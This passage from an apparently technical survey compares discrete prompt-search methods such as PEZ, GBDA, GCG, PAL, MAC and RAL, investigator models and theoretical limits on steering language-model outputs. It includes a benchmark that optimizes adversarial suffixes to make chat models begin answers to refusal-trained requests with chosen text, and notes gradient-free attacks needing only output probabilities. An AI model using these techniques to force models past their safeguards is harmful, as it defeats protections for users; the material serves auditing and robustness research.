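5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, project once more, and return the tokens.

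The idea comes from networks whose weights can take only a few values, such as −1 and 1. Rounding the weights after every training step loses small changes, so later training methods kept a continuous copy of the weights in which these changes could add up, and reached higher accuracy.

For a one-dimensional example, suppose there are tokens at 0 and 1, the free value is 0.4, and the step size is 0.05. The nearest token is 0, and the gradient there is −1, so the free value moves up to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. Once it passes 0.5, the nearest token is 1, and the prompt changes. A search that kept only the rounded value would move from 0 to 0.05, round back to 0, and never reach 1. Wen and colleagues report that such searches can stall and need careful tuning of the step size.

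If the gradient at token 1 is also −1, the free value continues to the right and the new token stays. If the gradient is +1, the free value goes back to 0.50. If a tie counts as token 0, the gradient is then −1 again, the value returns to 0.55, and the prompt alternates between the two tokens at every step.

A smaller step size does not stop the search from alternating between the two tokens. Ordinary gradient descent with small steps would settle at the minimum between 0 and 1, but no token lies there. The share of time the search spends at each token depends on the gradients at the tokens, not on the losses. With gradients of equal size, it spends half its time at each, even if the loss is 3 at token 0 and 1 at token 1. If the gradient at token 1 were +0.2 instead of +1, the search would spend five sixths of its time there, whether or not token 1 had the lower loss.

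PEZ is closer to AutoPrompt and GCG than it looks. With plain gradient steps, a free vector that started at the embedding e_start has moved to e_start − γG, where γ is the step size and G is the sum of all gradients so far. The nearest token v is the one with the smallest squared distance from this point. Expanding the square, leaving out what is the same for every token and dividing by 2γ shows that this token minimizes

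(e_v − e_start)·G + ‖e_v − e_start‖² / (2γ).

The first term is HotFlip's estimate of the effect of a swap, but with a sum of gradients instead of a single one. The second term penalizes distant tokens, and this penalty matters less as the gradients add up. PEZ therefore picks tokens using much the same information as AutoPrompt and GCG, but it accepts the top choice without first computing its true loss. Wen and colleagues used optimizers that rescale the gradients, so the formula only approximates their search.

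### GBDA and mixtures of tokens

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) presents GBDA, which relaxes the choice of tokens in another way. GBDA stores a score θ for every token at every prompt position, and a softmax converts the scores at each position into probabilities. It then adjusts the scores by gradient descent to lower the average loss of prompts sampled from these probabilities.

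A random draw has no useful derivative, so GBDA replaces it with a mixture. At each position the model receives a weighted average of all token embeddings, in which token j has the weight

wⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T).

Each g is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and T is the temperature. Picking the token with the highest θ + g would sample exactly from the probabilities. The formula, called the Gumbel-softmax, replaces that single pick with a weight for each token. For example, if two tokens differ by 0.5 in θ + g, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38 at T = 1, but 0.993 and 0.007 at T = 0.1.

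After optimization, GBDA samples real tokens and tests the resulting prompts. Guo and colleagues note that some samples can fail even when the optimization has succeeded, because the search lowered the loss for mixtures of tokens rather than individual tokens. They therefore sample repeatedly until a prompt works or they reach a limit.

Drawing the token at each position independently adds another difficulty, because a draw can mix tokens from different prompts. If two different two-token prompts both work, and the search gives each token of either prompt a probability of one half, then half of all draws mix tokens from the two prompts. With 20 positions and a probability of 0.9 for the best token at each, only 12 per cent of draws contain all the best tokens.

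GBDA succeeded at its original purpose of misleading classifiers, cutting BERT's accuracy on news stories from 95.1 to 2.5 per cent while keeping the altered texts similar to the originals. It almost always failed to make a model produce an exact string, even the three-token toxic comments that Jones and colleagues tried to force from GPT-2. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* describes it as a candidate method for finding planted triggers.

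### Recovering prompts from images

Wen and colleagues designed PEZ mainly for image generators. Given an image, they searched for a prompt that would make Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, produce a similar one. They used CLIP, a model that maps both images and texts to vectors, and maximized the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the image's. They did not run Stable Diffusion during the search.

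"Hard Prompts Made Easy" tested PEZ on 100 images from each of four collections: web images (LAION), everyday photographs (MS COCO), celebrity portraits (Celeb-A) and AI-generated art (Lexica.art). PEZ ran for 3,000 steps per image, and the prompts it found were used to generate new images. A larger CLIP model, not used in the search, then scored each new image's similarity to the original.

| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
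|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| AutoPrompt, no candidates | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| FluentPrompt | 8 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |

CLIP Interrogator combines a caption from another model with phrases from a bank of over 100,000. PEZ came close to its scores with about a tenth of the tokens. PEZ led the better of the other two gradient methods, FluentPrompt and a version of AutoPrompt, by at most 0.01. Both methods project onto tokens after every gradient step, and FluentPrompt also adds random noise. Wen and colleagues used this version of AutoPrompt because they thought the original's candidate checks required too much computation, so the table does not compare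 PEZ with a search that tests candidate token swaps.

The soft prompt did much worse than PEZ, although Stable Diffusion uses the same text encoder as CLIP. Free vectors can probably raise the similarity score without improving the picture, and restricting the search to real tokens makes this harder. Similarly, longer prompts consistently lowered the loss in the search, but the generated images were most similar to the originals with about 16 tokens.

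Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, compared PEZ with GCG and with a random search that tests single-token swaps without a gradient. They started from 100 human-written Stable Diffusion prompts, generated ten images from each, and tried to recover a prompt from every image. They ran all three searches for 3,000 steps and kept the best prompt from each run.

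The resulting images were compared by FID, a distance between two sets of images that is lower when the sets are more alike. The original prompts scored 209.8 and PEZ scored 280.4. GCG and random search scored worse than PEZ, which also needed much less time. An ordinary image-captioning model did better than all three searches, at 270.1, and PRISM, which has a language model revise the prompt repeatedly, reached 262.0.

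GCG did slightly better than PEZ on CLIP similarity, which the searches were maximizing. GCG found a prompt close to its best within about 25 steps and then hardly improved. PEZ improved more slowly, and Williams and colleagues write that it "oscillates wildly". Its average prompt was much worse than its best, so its results depend on saving the best prompt along the way. The number of prompt tokens made no clear difference to any of the three searches, as long as there were at least eight.

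### Classifying texts

Wen and colleagues also used PEZ to find ten-token prompts that help GPT-2 classify texts. The SST-2 dataset contains film reviews and the Amazon dataset contains product reviews, both with two labels. AG News contains news articles in four categories. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt | SST-2 | AG News | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt, no candidates | 87.6 | 74.4 | 87.8 |
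| FluentPrompt | 88.3 | 74.6 | 87.4 |
| PEZ | 88.1 | 77.1 | 87.7 |
| Soft prompt | 93.4 | 92.8 | 94.7 |

PEZ was ahead only on AG News. With a fixed template and no optimized tokens, GPT-2 scored 80.8 per cent on SST-2 and 58.3 per cent on AG News, so PEZ achieved a little over half of the soft prompt's improvement on both tasks. Unlike soft prompts, PEZ's prompts can also be used on models with different embeddings. Prompts found on GPT-2 with an added fluency term raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B on SST-2 from 58.7 to 72.4 per cent.

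### Approximate goals and exact strings

Image recovery and classification can both work with prompts that are only partly suitable. For one picture of a goblin, PEZ found a prompt that included "goofy smiling scary creepy" and "orc". Leaving out the word "goblin" lowered the prompt's similarity to the picture, but "orc" made up for much of this. In classification, the model only has to rank the right label above one to three others.

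An exact match has no such tolerance, because small differences per token compound over a long target. This explains only part of PEZ's failure on strings, since PEZ was also far behind GCG in average loss per token. Williams and colleagues found the contrast with image prompts puzzling and suggested that the models or the shapes of their losses might differ. The contrast is smaller than it seems, because GCG was also better than PEZ at raising CLIP similarity. PEZ did better on the images themselves, for which CLIP similarity is only a proxy. With a fixed string, lowering the target loss is much closer to the actual goal, so the better optimizer has a clear advantage.

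### Why the search itself falls short

The projection is coarse, since a free vector can move a long way before its token changes, and then the input jumps to another embedding. The gradient at the old token may be a poor guide to the loss at the new one. But the same is true of image prompts, where PEZ nearly equals GCG on the objective. Coarse projection can therefore be the explanation only if the loss is also more sensitive to individual tokens than it is for image prompts.

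Oscillation probably does more harm when the target is a string than when it is an image. PEZ moves all its free vectors at every step, while GCG keeps the rest of the prompt fixed when it replaces a token. If 19 of 20 tokens are already right, GCG can keep them and test replacements for the last one. In PEZ, the gradients at those 19 tokens are seldom zero, so their free vectors continue to drift. If each had a 5 per cent chance of changing its token at a given step, all 19 would stay the same only 38 per cent of the time. Saving the best prompt is enough for images because many prompts are good and the search passes through some of them, but it doesn't help with strings if the search never passes through an exact match.

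PEZ also tries far fewer prompts than GCG. In 3,000 steps it tries at most 3,000, and fewer if its tokens stay the same for several steps, while GCG tests about 1.5 million in the same number of steps. PEZ still did well on images, so trying few prompts is not always a handicap. In the test on fixed strings, PEZ tried at most 8,000 prompts per target, about 3 per cent as many as GCG, but it also used far less computation. Comparing the two methods at equal compute removes that imbalance.

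A badly chosen step size could make the search worse. In the one-dimensional example, moving from token 0 to token 1 takes about 10 steps at a step size of 0.05 but about 500 at 0.001. Very large steps can skip over useful tokens. For classification, Wen and colleagues tried step sizes of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and reported the best result. Tuning the step size can keep a search from stalling, but it cannot stop the search from alternating between two tokens whose gradients point towards each other.

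The main cause is most likely that PEZ does not check candidates. Random search, which tests swaps without a gradient, did about as well as GCG on images, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a variant of GCG worked about as well on language models with random numbers in place of the gradient. Both results suggest much of GCG's success comes from computing true losses and keeping the best candidate, which PEZ does not do. A version of PEZ that accepted a new token only if it lowered the true loss would test this explanation. But continuous search need not fail on discrete prompts, since a later relaxation called SODA works better.

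## Fourteen search methods compared at equal compute

Published comparisons of search methods often gave some methods much more computation than others, as in the tests of PEZ against GCG and of ARCA against AutoPrompt. Results from separate papers are even harder to compare, because the models, targets, prompt lengths and numbers of candidates differ. According to Ben-Tov and Sharif, new methods often come with a new loss or other additions, so the search may contribute little to an improvement. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than the older ones they test it against.

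In June 2026, Ben-Tov and Sharif published a comparison of 14 methods that all had the same computing budget.

### The test

The four models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B, released between 2024 and 2026. Each search chose only the 20 tokens after a fixed request, to try to make the model begin its reply with a given text. Ben-Tov and Sharif used 15 requests of the kind developers train chat models to refuse, each with its own target text, and ran every method three times per request with different random seeds. Across the four models, this gave 180 tasks and, with 14 methods, 2,520 runs.

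All runs started from random tokens, used the ordinary target loss, and were limited to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly what one original GCG run uses. Counting operations is fairer than counting minutes because running time depends heavily on how well the program is written. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran their version of GCG and nanoGCG, a popular alternative, for 500 steps each on Gemma-3-12B. The two programs reached average losses of 0.60 and 0.63, a negligible difference, but one took about 60 minutes and the other 149.

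For each task, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss each reached at any point, then averaged each method's ranks. Ranking keeps a few very difficult targets from dominating the result, but hides how far apart the losses are.

To decide which differences could be chance, they used a standard test for average ranks. With k methods and N tasks, two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are further apart than the critical difference

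CD = q · √(k(k + 1) / (6N)),

where q is a constant that depends on k and the significance level. For 14 methods at the 5 per cent level, q is about 3.35, and 180 tasks give a critical difference of 1.48.

### The ranking

The table shows the approximate mean ranks of four leading methods. It also shows the estimated number of steps each could take within the budget, assuming that the budget allows 500 GCG steps, that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, and that a step consists only of computing the gradient and checking candidates.

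| Method | Basis for choosing candidates | Candidates per step | Estimated steps | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Current gradient | 128 | 1,970 | 3 |
| MAC | Current and earlier gradients | 256 | 990 | 3.5 |
| GCG | Current gradient | 512 | 500 | 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers | 32 | 8,050 | 5 |

PEZ and GBDA were well behind, even though they now had as much computation as GCG. A PEZ step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so the budget allowed tens of thousands of steps. Lack of computation is therefore not the main reason PEZ did poorly.

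HotFlip came last, significantly behind every other method. At each step in this test, it made the token swap with the lowest loss as estimated from the gradient, and never computed the true loss of alternatives.

Two methods based on beam search, BEAST and AdvDecoding, also did poorly. They choose the 20 tokens from left to right, picking from tokens to which a language model assigns a high probability of coming next, and stop after the last one. By then they had used less than a tenth of the compute budget, which partly explains their low ranks.

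PAL's lead over GCG is only just larger than the critical difference, and the test treats all 180 tasks as independent. But the three runs on each request and model may favour the same methods. If they always produced the same ranking, there would effectively be 60 tasks, the critical difference would rise to about 2.6, and PAL's lead would no longer be significant.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also ranked the methods by the best loss reached within smaller budgets. The Spearman correlation with the original ranking was 0.98 at a third of the budget and 0.91 at a tenth, but only 0.58 at a thirtieth. A thirtieth of the budget allows about 17 GCG steps, too few to replace each of the 20 tokens once. PAL was first and HotFlip last at every budget. The beam searches ranked higher at small budgets, because they lower the loss quickly before they stop improving, but they still trailed PAL, MAC and RAL.

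The methods also ranked similarly on a different task. Ben-Tov and Sharif had them add 30 tokens to a passage to bring its embedding closer to those of a set of search queries. Across four embedding models, PAL had a mean rank of 2.31, MAC 2.48 and GCG 3.14. The correlation with the ranking on language models was 0.94. With only 96 tasks, the critical difference was 2.03, so the top three were statistically tied.

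### What PAL and MAC change

MAC, a method by Zhang and Wei, adds momentum to GCG. In ordinary gradient descent, momentum means that each step also follows the directions of earlier steps. According to *MomentumSMoE* (2024), which applies the technique inside neural networks, this can make the path smoother and reduce oscillation. A token search has no smooth path to follow, so MAC uses momentum only to rank replacement tokens. If gₜ is the token gradient at step t, a common form of momentum ranks tokens by

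mₜ = gₜ + μ·mₜ₋₁ = gₜ + μ·gₜ₋₁ + μ²·gₜ₋₂ + …

With μ = 0.6, the benchmark's value, the current gradient has 40 per cent of the total weight and the latest five gradients together have 92 per cent.

For example, suppose token A has a derivative of −3 at the current step but had +1 at each of the two previous steps, and token B had −2 at all three. GCG ranks A higher because a more negative derivative predicts a lower loss. The sum over three steps is −3 + 0.6 + 0.36 = −2.04 for A and −2 − 1.2 − 0.72 = −3.92 for B, so MAC prefers B. This can help if A's current derivative is a fluke of one prompt. Successive prompts differ in only one token, so the earlier gradients are usually still relevant. MAC reuses gradients it has already computed, so its momentum takes no extra passes through the network, unlike ARCA's averaging.

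*PAL* (2024) introduced a method for models whose gradients the searcher cannot compute. The method uses gradients from a second, open model instead. Ben-Tov and Sharif had access to the gradients of all four models, so they used each model as its own substitute. This reduced the method to a version of GCG with slightly different candidate sampling and a quarter as many candidates per step.

This smaller batch may explain much of PAL's success. Among the three methods in the table that use gradients, those that check fewer candidates per step rank higher. At equal compute, a method that checks 128 candidates per step instead of 512 can change the prompt almost four times as often. MAC's batch is half the size of GCG's, so momentum may not be the only reason MAC ranks above GCG.

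Ben-Tov and Sharif combined PAL's batch size with MAC's momentum to make McPAL. McPAL's mean rank among 15 methods was 3.26, compared with 3.49 for PAL and 4.03 for MAC. These gaps are smaller than the critical difference of 1.60, so momentum made no detectable difference once the batch was small. Ben-Tov and Sharif also mention Panfilov and colleagues (2026), who used AI agents to design new search methods and who describe those methods as the state of the art.

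### Random numbers in place of the gradient

RAL is PAL without the gradient. It tries random single-token swaps and computes their true losses, as the other methods do. Its mean rank was nearly the same as GCG's. The paper "PAL", which introduced both methods, had already called RAL surprisingly effective, though weaker than the full method.

HotFlip relies on the gradient and never checks a candidate's true loss, while RAL checks true losses and ignores the gradient. RAL finished near the top and HotFlip at the bottom, which is strong evidence that checking true losses contributes more to these searches than the token gradient.

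But RAL's near tie with GCG does not show that the gradient is useless. RAL also used a much smaller batch, so it took about 16 times as many steps as GCG, which may have made up for its poorer candidates. Suppose that one random swap in 20 would lower the loss, as may well be true early in a search. A batch of 32 then contains an improvement 81 per cent of the time. Sixteen such batches produce about 13 improvements, while one batch of 512, which takes the same compute, produces only one, though probably a bigger one. Later, perhaps only one swap in 1,000 helps. Sixteen small batches then produce 0.5 improvements on average, and the large batch has a 40 per cent chance of producing one. Small batches are thus more efficient early on and no worse later, provided that the search keeps its current prompt when no candidate is better.

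PAL is a better comparison for RAL than GCG is, since PAL and RAL are versions of the same method. PAL was about two ranks ahead of RAL, more than the critical difference, which suggests that the gradient helps. The comparison is still imperfect because PAL checked 128 candidates per step and RAL checked 32. Running one method with and without the gradient at several batch sizes would separate the effect of the gradient from that of batch size.

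RAL's result matters to auditors who cannot compute gradients, because RAL needs only the target loss. It could work through an interface that accepts chosen tokens and returns the probabilities of the target's tokens. Most of the other methods in the benchmark need the model's weights, or at least a similar open model.

### Measuring the estimate directly

Some researchers have tested the gradient estimate by comparing it with true losses. *Faster-GCG* (2024), which proposes a modified GCG, did so over a search of 100 steps. At every tenth step, it took the 64 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and ranked them again by their true loss, for a total of 640 pairs of ranks. It measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient,

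2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²),

where μₓ and μᵧ are the means of the two sets of ranks, σₓ² and σᵧ² their variances, and σₓᵧ their covariance. Two rankings of the same 64 tokens have equal means and variances, so the coefficient is simply the correlation between the ranks. It came to 0.044. With 640 pairs, chance alone would often produce a value that large.

The order within the top 64 was therefore almost worthless. But the test covered only tokens that the gradient had already selected, the top 0.2 per cent of a 32,000-token vocabulary. A ranking can separate these tokens from the rest and still order them badly. Cardoso and colleagues obtained results on the whole vocabulary that fit this explanation. They also drew replacements from the tokens to which the model assigned a high probability at a position. Many of these lowered the loss despite mediocre gradient ranks, so a shortlist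 based on the gradient would have missed them.

Distance explains part of the error. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses gradients to find tokens that models handle abnormally, points out that AutoPrompt and GCG do not take distance into account. When *Faster-GCG* added a penalty for distant tokens, the correlation between the estimate and the true rank rose from 0.044 to 0.285. The estimate still accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in true rank.

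A gradient that ranks the vocabulary only roughly can still save computation. If it doubles the share of helpful swaps among the candidates, a search needs about half as many checks to find one. The gradient doesn't have to be exact either. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's backward pass with a predicted gradient, on the grounds that the search still uses true losses to choose each swap. The backward pass is a tiny part of a GCG step, so predicting the gradient saves little there, but it can save much more when batches are small.

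### What the ranking does not measure

The benchmark ranks methods by loss, but a low loss does not guarantee an exact match. GCG's average loss of 0.60 on Gemma-3-12B is presumably per target token, which would correspond to a typical probability of 0.55 per token, or about 1 in 400 for a ten-token target. At that loss, greedy decoding may still produce some targets but will miss others. Ben-Tov and Sharif also generated replies and scored them with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. Methods with lower losses produced replies closer to the target, and the rankings by loss and by BLEU had a correlation of magnitude 0.96. But BLEU gives credit for partial overlap, so this result does not show how often each method forced the exact text.

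Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly used the settings from the original papers and did not tune them for each model. Since batch size seems to matter so much, GCG might equal PAL if it also checked 128 candidates per step. AutoPrompt and ARCA used GCG's batch size of 512, which may have hurt their results too. The ranking is therefore better evidence about which existing versions to use than about which underlying idea is best.

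### Training a model to write the prompts

All 14 methods start afresh for every target. An alternative is to train a second language model, called an investigator, that reads a target and writes a prompt for it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) audited Llama-3.1 8B with an investigator based on the same model. They trained it in three stages:

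1. Run the audited model on many ordinary prompts, and train the investigator to predict each prompt from its greedy completion.
2. Give the investigator new targets, let it write several prompts for each, and compute the target's probability after every prompt. Train the investigator to prefer the prompts that made the target more probable.
3. Repeat the second stage with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions would have written, so that the investigator finds other ways to produce the same text.

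None of these stages uses the audited model's gradient. Like RAL, the method needs only the probability of the target.

Training takes a lot of computation, but each further target then takes little. For ordinary web text, the first stage used a million pairs of prompts and completions, and the later stages used 25,000 targets. By a common rule, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. If each pair has 128 tokens, one pass over a million pairs with an eight-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, equal to about 20 searches at the benchmark's limit. The later stages add to this. All the experiments ran on one machine with eight data-centre graphics cards.

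For each target, the trained investigator writes 25 prompts of at most 128 tokens, and the search returns the one that makes the target most probable. Writing and scoring the prompts takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP for a short target, less than a thousandth of the benchmark's limit for one search. Training an investigator therefore makes sense for an auditor with many targets of the same kind. For a few unusual targets, searching for each one separately probably takes less compute overall, and it needs no preparation.

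Li and colleagues tested for exact matches on 574 statements from Zou and colleagues' collection. The investigator succeeded on 98.8 per cent, and they quote 57.0 per cent for GCG. They warn that the figures are not directly comparable, because GCG's comes from LLaMA-2 and a different selection of statements. The investigator's prompts could also be more than six times as long as GCG's. After only the first of its two training stages, the investigator's success rate was 2.6 per cent. A much smaller investigator, with one billion parameters, did as well as the large one on these statements, but too much second-stage training could make either the prompts or the results much worse.

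The investigator's prompts are mostly readable, unlike GCG's, but in the examples printed for this test they quote the target and ask the model to repeat it. Jones and colleagues' rule against copying would exclude all of these examples. On ordinary web text, the investigator also learned to repeat the target at first, and for a passage about red pandas it put most of the passage in the prompt. After the penalty in the third stage, it found other approaches, such as listing relevant facts or writing an opening that the passage would naturally continue. An auditor can learn more from these prompts about what the model associates with a text, but the 98.8 per cent figure does not measure how often they work.

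## Prompt length and the reach of a single next token

Ben-Tov and Sharif gave every search method 20 tokens to choose, so their benchmark does not show how much a shorter prompt can do. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues tested prompts of one to ten tokens on the open models Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. To keep the problem manageable, they used single-token targets. The model receives a prompt followed by a fixed Wikipedia text, and the search may change only the prompt.

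Suppose the text ends with "the river flows into the" and the target is "piano". The search looks for a few tokens that, placed before the text, make "piano" the most probable next token. AutoPrompt also used single-token targets, but one trigger had to work for every fact in a relation. Here each pair of text and target has its own prompt.

### Reachable sets

Bhargava and colleagues borrow their terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how an input signal can steer a system to a desired state. For a fixed text x₀ and a maximum prompt length k, the reachable set contains every token that some prompt u of at most k tokens makes the most probable next token:

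R_k(x₀) = {y : y = argmax_v p(v | u, x₀) for some u with |u| ≤ k}

The set can only grow with k, because the prompts of at most ten tokens include all those of at most four.

In the strictest sense, a model is controllable if every output is reachable from every text. Nobody could check this, so Bhargava and colleagues define a statistical version. A model is k–ε controllable on a collection of text–target pairs if

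P(y ∉ R_k(x₀)) ≤ ε

for a pair (x₀, y) drawn at random from the collection. If prompts of up to ten tokens can reach the target in 970 of 1,000 pairs, for example, the model is 10–0.03 controllable on those pairs. The value of ε depends heavily on the collection, since the same model may be easy to steer towards likely tokens and hard to steer towards unlikely ones.

### Lengthening the prompt step by step

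For each pair, the search begins with a one-token prompt and tries a longer one only if the target does not yet rank first. Up to three tokens, it builds the prompt backwards:

1. Put every token in the vocabulary before the text in turn, and compute the target's probability each time.
2. Keep the token that gives the target the highest probability.
3. If the target still does not rank first, repeat the process with another token in front of those already chosen.

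If this fails, the search switches to GCG and starts again from random tokens, first with four positions, then six, eight and ten. Each GCG run has 34 steps with 768 candidates per step, or about 26,000 in all, a tenth of what Zou and colleagues used per target. On a seven-billion-parameter model, a GCG run took about two minutes on one A100 graphics card, and each token of the backward search took one to four minutes.

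Bhargava and colleagues found that the backward search did better than GCG on prompts of up to three tokens, and GCG did better on longer ones. The backward search may do better on short prompts because it tests more candidates. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,500 tokens, so the backward search tests more than twice as many candidates to add a single token as GCG tests in an entire run.

As with other search methods, a failure does not prove that the target is unreachable. For a two-token prompt, the backward search chooses one token and keeps it fixed while it looks for the other, so it tests only about 65,500 of the 4.3 billion possible pairs. It can even miss a one-token prompt that works, although it tries every token, because the token that gives the target the highest probability may not be the one that makes the target the most likely next token.

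The share of successful searches is therefore a lower bound on reach, and the share of failures is an upper bound on ε for the pairs tested. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) also treats prompt search results as a lower bound. Some successes may rely on repetition, since neither algorithm prevents the target from appearing in the prompt.

### Likely and unlikely targets

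In the first experiment, the target was the token that came next in the Wikipedia article after a text of 8 to 32 tokens. In the second, the targets were the model's 75 most probable next tokens for each text. For the third, Bhargava and colleagues drew targets evenly from the model's whole probability ranking. The table gives the percentage of targets reached with at most ten prompt tokens.

| Targets | Model | Pairs | Reached |
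|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 97.2 |
| True next token | Llama-7b | 5,000 | 98.6 |
| True next token | Falcon-40b | 500 | 97.0 |
| 75 most probable tokens | Falcon-7b | 1,875 | 89.4 |
| 75 most probable tokens | Llama-7b | 1,875 | 85.5 |
| 75 most probable tokens | Falcon-40b | 750 | 85.7 |
| Whole ranking | Falcon-7b | 616 | 46.4 |

The first experiment is the easiest, because a language model often ranks the true next token first or close to first without help. The second is a better test of steering, since at most one of the 75 targets for each text can already rank first.

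The differences between models in the second experiment are unreliable. The 1,875 pairs come from only 25 texts, and the 750 pairs for Falcon-40b from only 10, so a few unusually hard texts could shift a result by several points. Llama-7b had the highest success rate in the first experiment and the lowest in the second. Bhargava and colleagues also warn against comparing model families directly, because Llama's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, less than half as many as Falcon's.

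In the third experiment, the model gave a very low probability to nearly all the target tokens. The 75 most likely tokens make up about 0.1 per cent of Falcon's vocabulary, so a uniform random draw of 616 targets would on average include fewer than one of them. The search reached 286 of the 616 targets. The other 330 may be unreachable, may need a prompt of more than ten tokens, or may have prompts that the search missed.

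### Does a lower rank need a longer prompt?

Among the 286 successes, the prompt length needed hardly depended on the target's initial rank. Some of the least probable tokens in the vocabulary became the most probable after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. The target's initial loss also predicted length poorly, although targets with a very low loss never needed a long prompt.

A token's initial rank is based on its probability after the text alone, and adding a prompt can change what kind of text is likely to follow. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that a low initial probability does not guarantee that a token is unreachable. An auditor therefore cannot rule out an output just because the model assigns it a low probability in an ordinary context.

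But the comparison covers only successes. If many low-ranked tokens need prompts of 11 or 20 tokens, the comparison leaves them out as failures, which makes rank look less important than it is. Rank clearly affects whether the search succeeds, since Falcon-7b's success rate was 89.4 per cent for the top 75 tokens and 46.4 per cent for the whole ranking.

Bhargava and colleagues also noticed that the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as the maximum length increased, so each additional token cut failures by about the same factor. They ask whether this pattern holds beyond ten tokens. Longer prompts may not be the only cause of the improvement, because a target that fails at four tokens gets new searches at six, eight and ten. If every GCG run had a 50 per cent chance of success regardless of length, failures would halve at each of these lengths, which would also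 give a straight line. Repeating the search several times at one length would show how much of the improvement comes from extra attempts.

### A limit on self-attention

Searches can only show that an output is reachable. To show that some outputs are unreachable, Bhargava and colleagues prove a theorem about self-attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. At each position, a self-attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors derived from the tokens. A prompt can change the layer's output for the fixed text only by contributing to these averages.

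Take one position in the text and a desired output vector for it. Let d be the part of the layer's output that is perpendicular to the desired vector when the layer receives the text alone. The prompt has to cancel d. According to the theorem, no prompt of k vectors can do so if

‖d‖ > k · e^α · σ · M / g.

Here M is the maximum length of a prompt vector, and σ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector before averaging. The weights in the average are exponentials divided by their sum. Before this division, each prompt vector has weight at most e^α, and the text has total weight g.

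The formula follows from comparing the contributions of the text and the prompt before the division. The text contributes g·d in the perpendicular direction. Each prompt vector contributes at most e^α·σ·M, so k of them can cancel at most k·e^α·σ·M. If g·‖d‖ is larger than this, a perpendicular component remains, and the output differs from the desired vector.

For example, suppose ‖d‖ = 2, g = 20, σ·M = 3 and α = 1, so e^α is about 2.7. Each prompt vector can then cancel at most 0.41. Four vectors can cancel at most 1.63, so they cannot produce the desired output. Five could cancel up to 2.04, so the theorem no longer rules it out. Five may still not be enough, because the bound assumes that every vector acts in the best direction with the greatest possible weight.

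The bound can easily be too loose to exclude anything. If α is 10 instead of 1, each vector in the example could cancel about 3,300. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose when the layer stretches a few directions much more than the rest. They also write that a larger g may make outputs easier to reach, but their formula implies the opposite, because more weight on the text leaves the prompt less influence.

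The theorem covers only a single self-attention layer, without the nonlinear steps between layers or the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It also concerns exact output vectors, whereas the experiments check only which token ranks first. It therefore cannot show whether any of the 330 failures with Falcon-7b were unavoidable.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, also find that self-attention alone cannot always produce every output. But they show that with the omitted parts of modern transformers, residual connections and normalization of each layer's input, every sequence of output vectors has an input that produces it.

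Their proof shows that some input x satisfies x + f(norm(x)) = y, where f is the layer and y is the desired output. Normalized vectors have bounded length, so the values of f are bounded too. The equation can be rewritten as x = y − f(norm(x)), and the right-hand side is a continuous function of x that maps a sufficiently large ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this function maps at least one point of the ball to itself, and that point is the required input.

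Jiang and Haghtalab let every input vector vary freely, including those of the text that Bhargava and colleagues hold fixed, so this result does not contradict the theorem on self-attention. Jiang and Haghtalab found free input vectors for which GPT-2's last layer produced a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published six years after the model's release. They note that their theorems do not apply directly to prompts made of real tokens.

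### Tokens that can never rank first

For some tokens, we can prove that no prompt of any length can make them the most probable. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) examines the last step of a model, which computes each token's logit from a vector h as w·h + b, where each token has its own weight vector w and constant b.

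If the constants are all zero and one token's weight vector is a weighted average of three others, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits and can never exceed the largest of them. Greedy decoding will therefore never produce that token, whatever the earlier layers compute.

To test a token t, Grivas and colleagues look for a vector h that satisfies

(wᵢ − w_t)·h + (bᵢ − b_t) < 0

for every other token i. This is a linear programming problem, which standard algorithms can solve exactly. If there is no solution, the token can never rank first. The exact test is slow, so they first use a quick search that finds a suitable h for most tokens, and run the exact test only on the rest.

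They found no such tokens in seven language models. In 13 of 143 translation models they found some, mostly rare and garbled ones. These results suggest that the last layer seldom makes a token unreachable. Running the test on Falcon-7b would show whether the last layer explains any of the 330 failures. A token that passes the test can still be unreachable, because there may be no prompt that produces a suitable h.

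### Counting prompts and longer targets

For longer targets, the number of prompts sets a limit, because each prompt has only one greedy completion. With a vocabulary of |V| tokens, prompts of n tokens can reach at most a fraction

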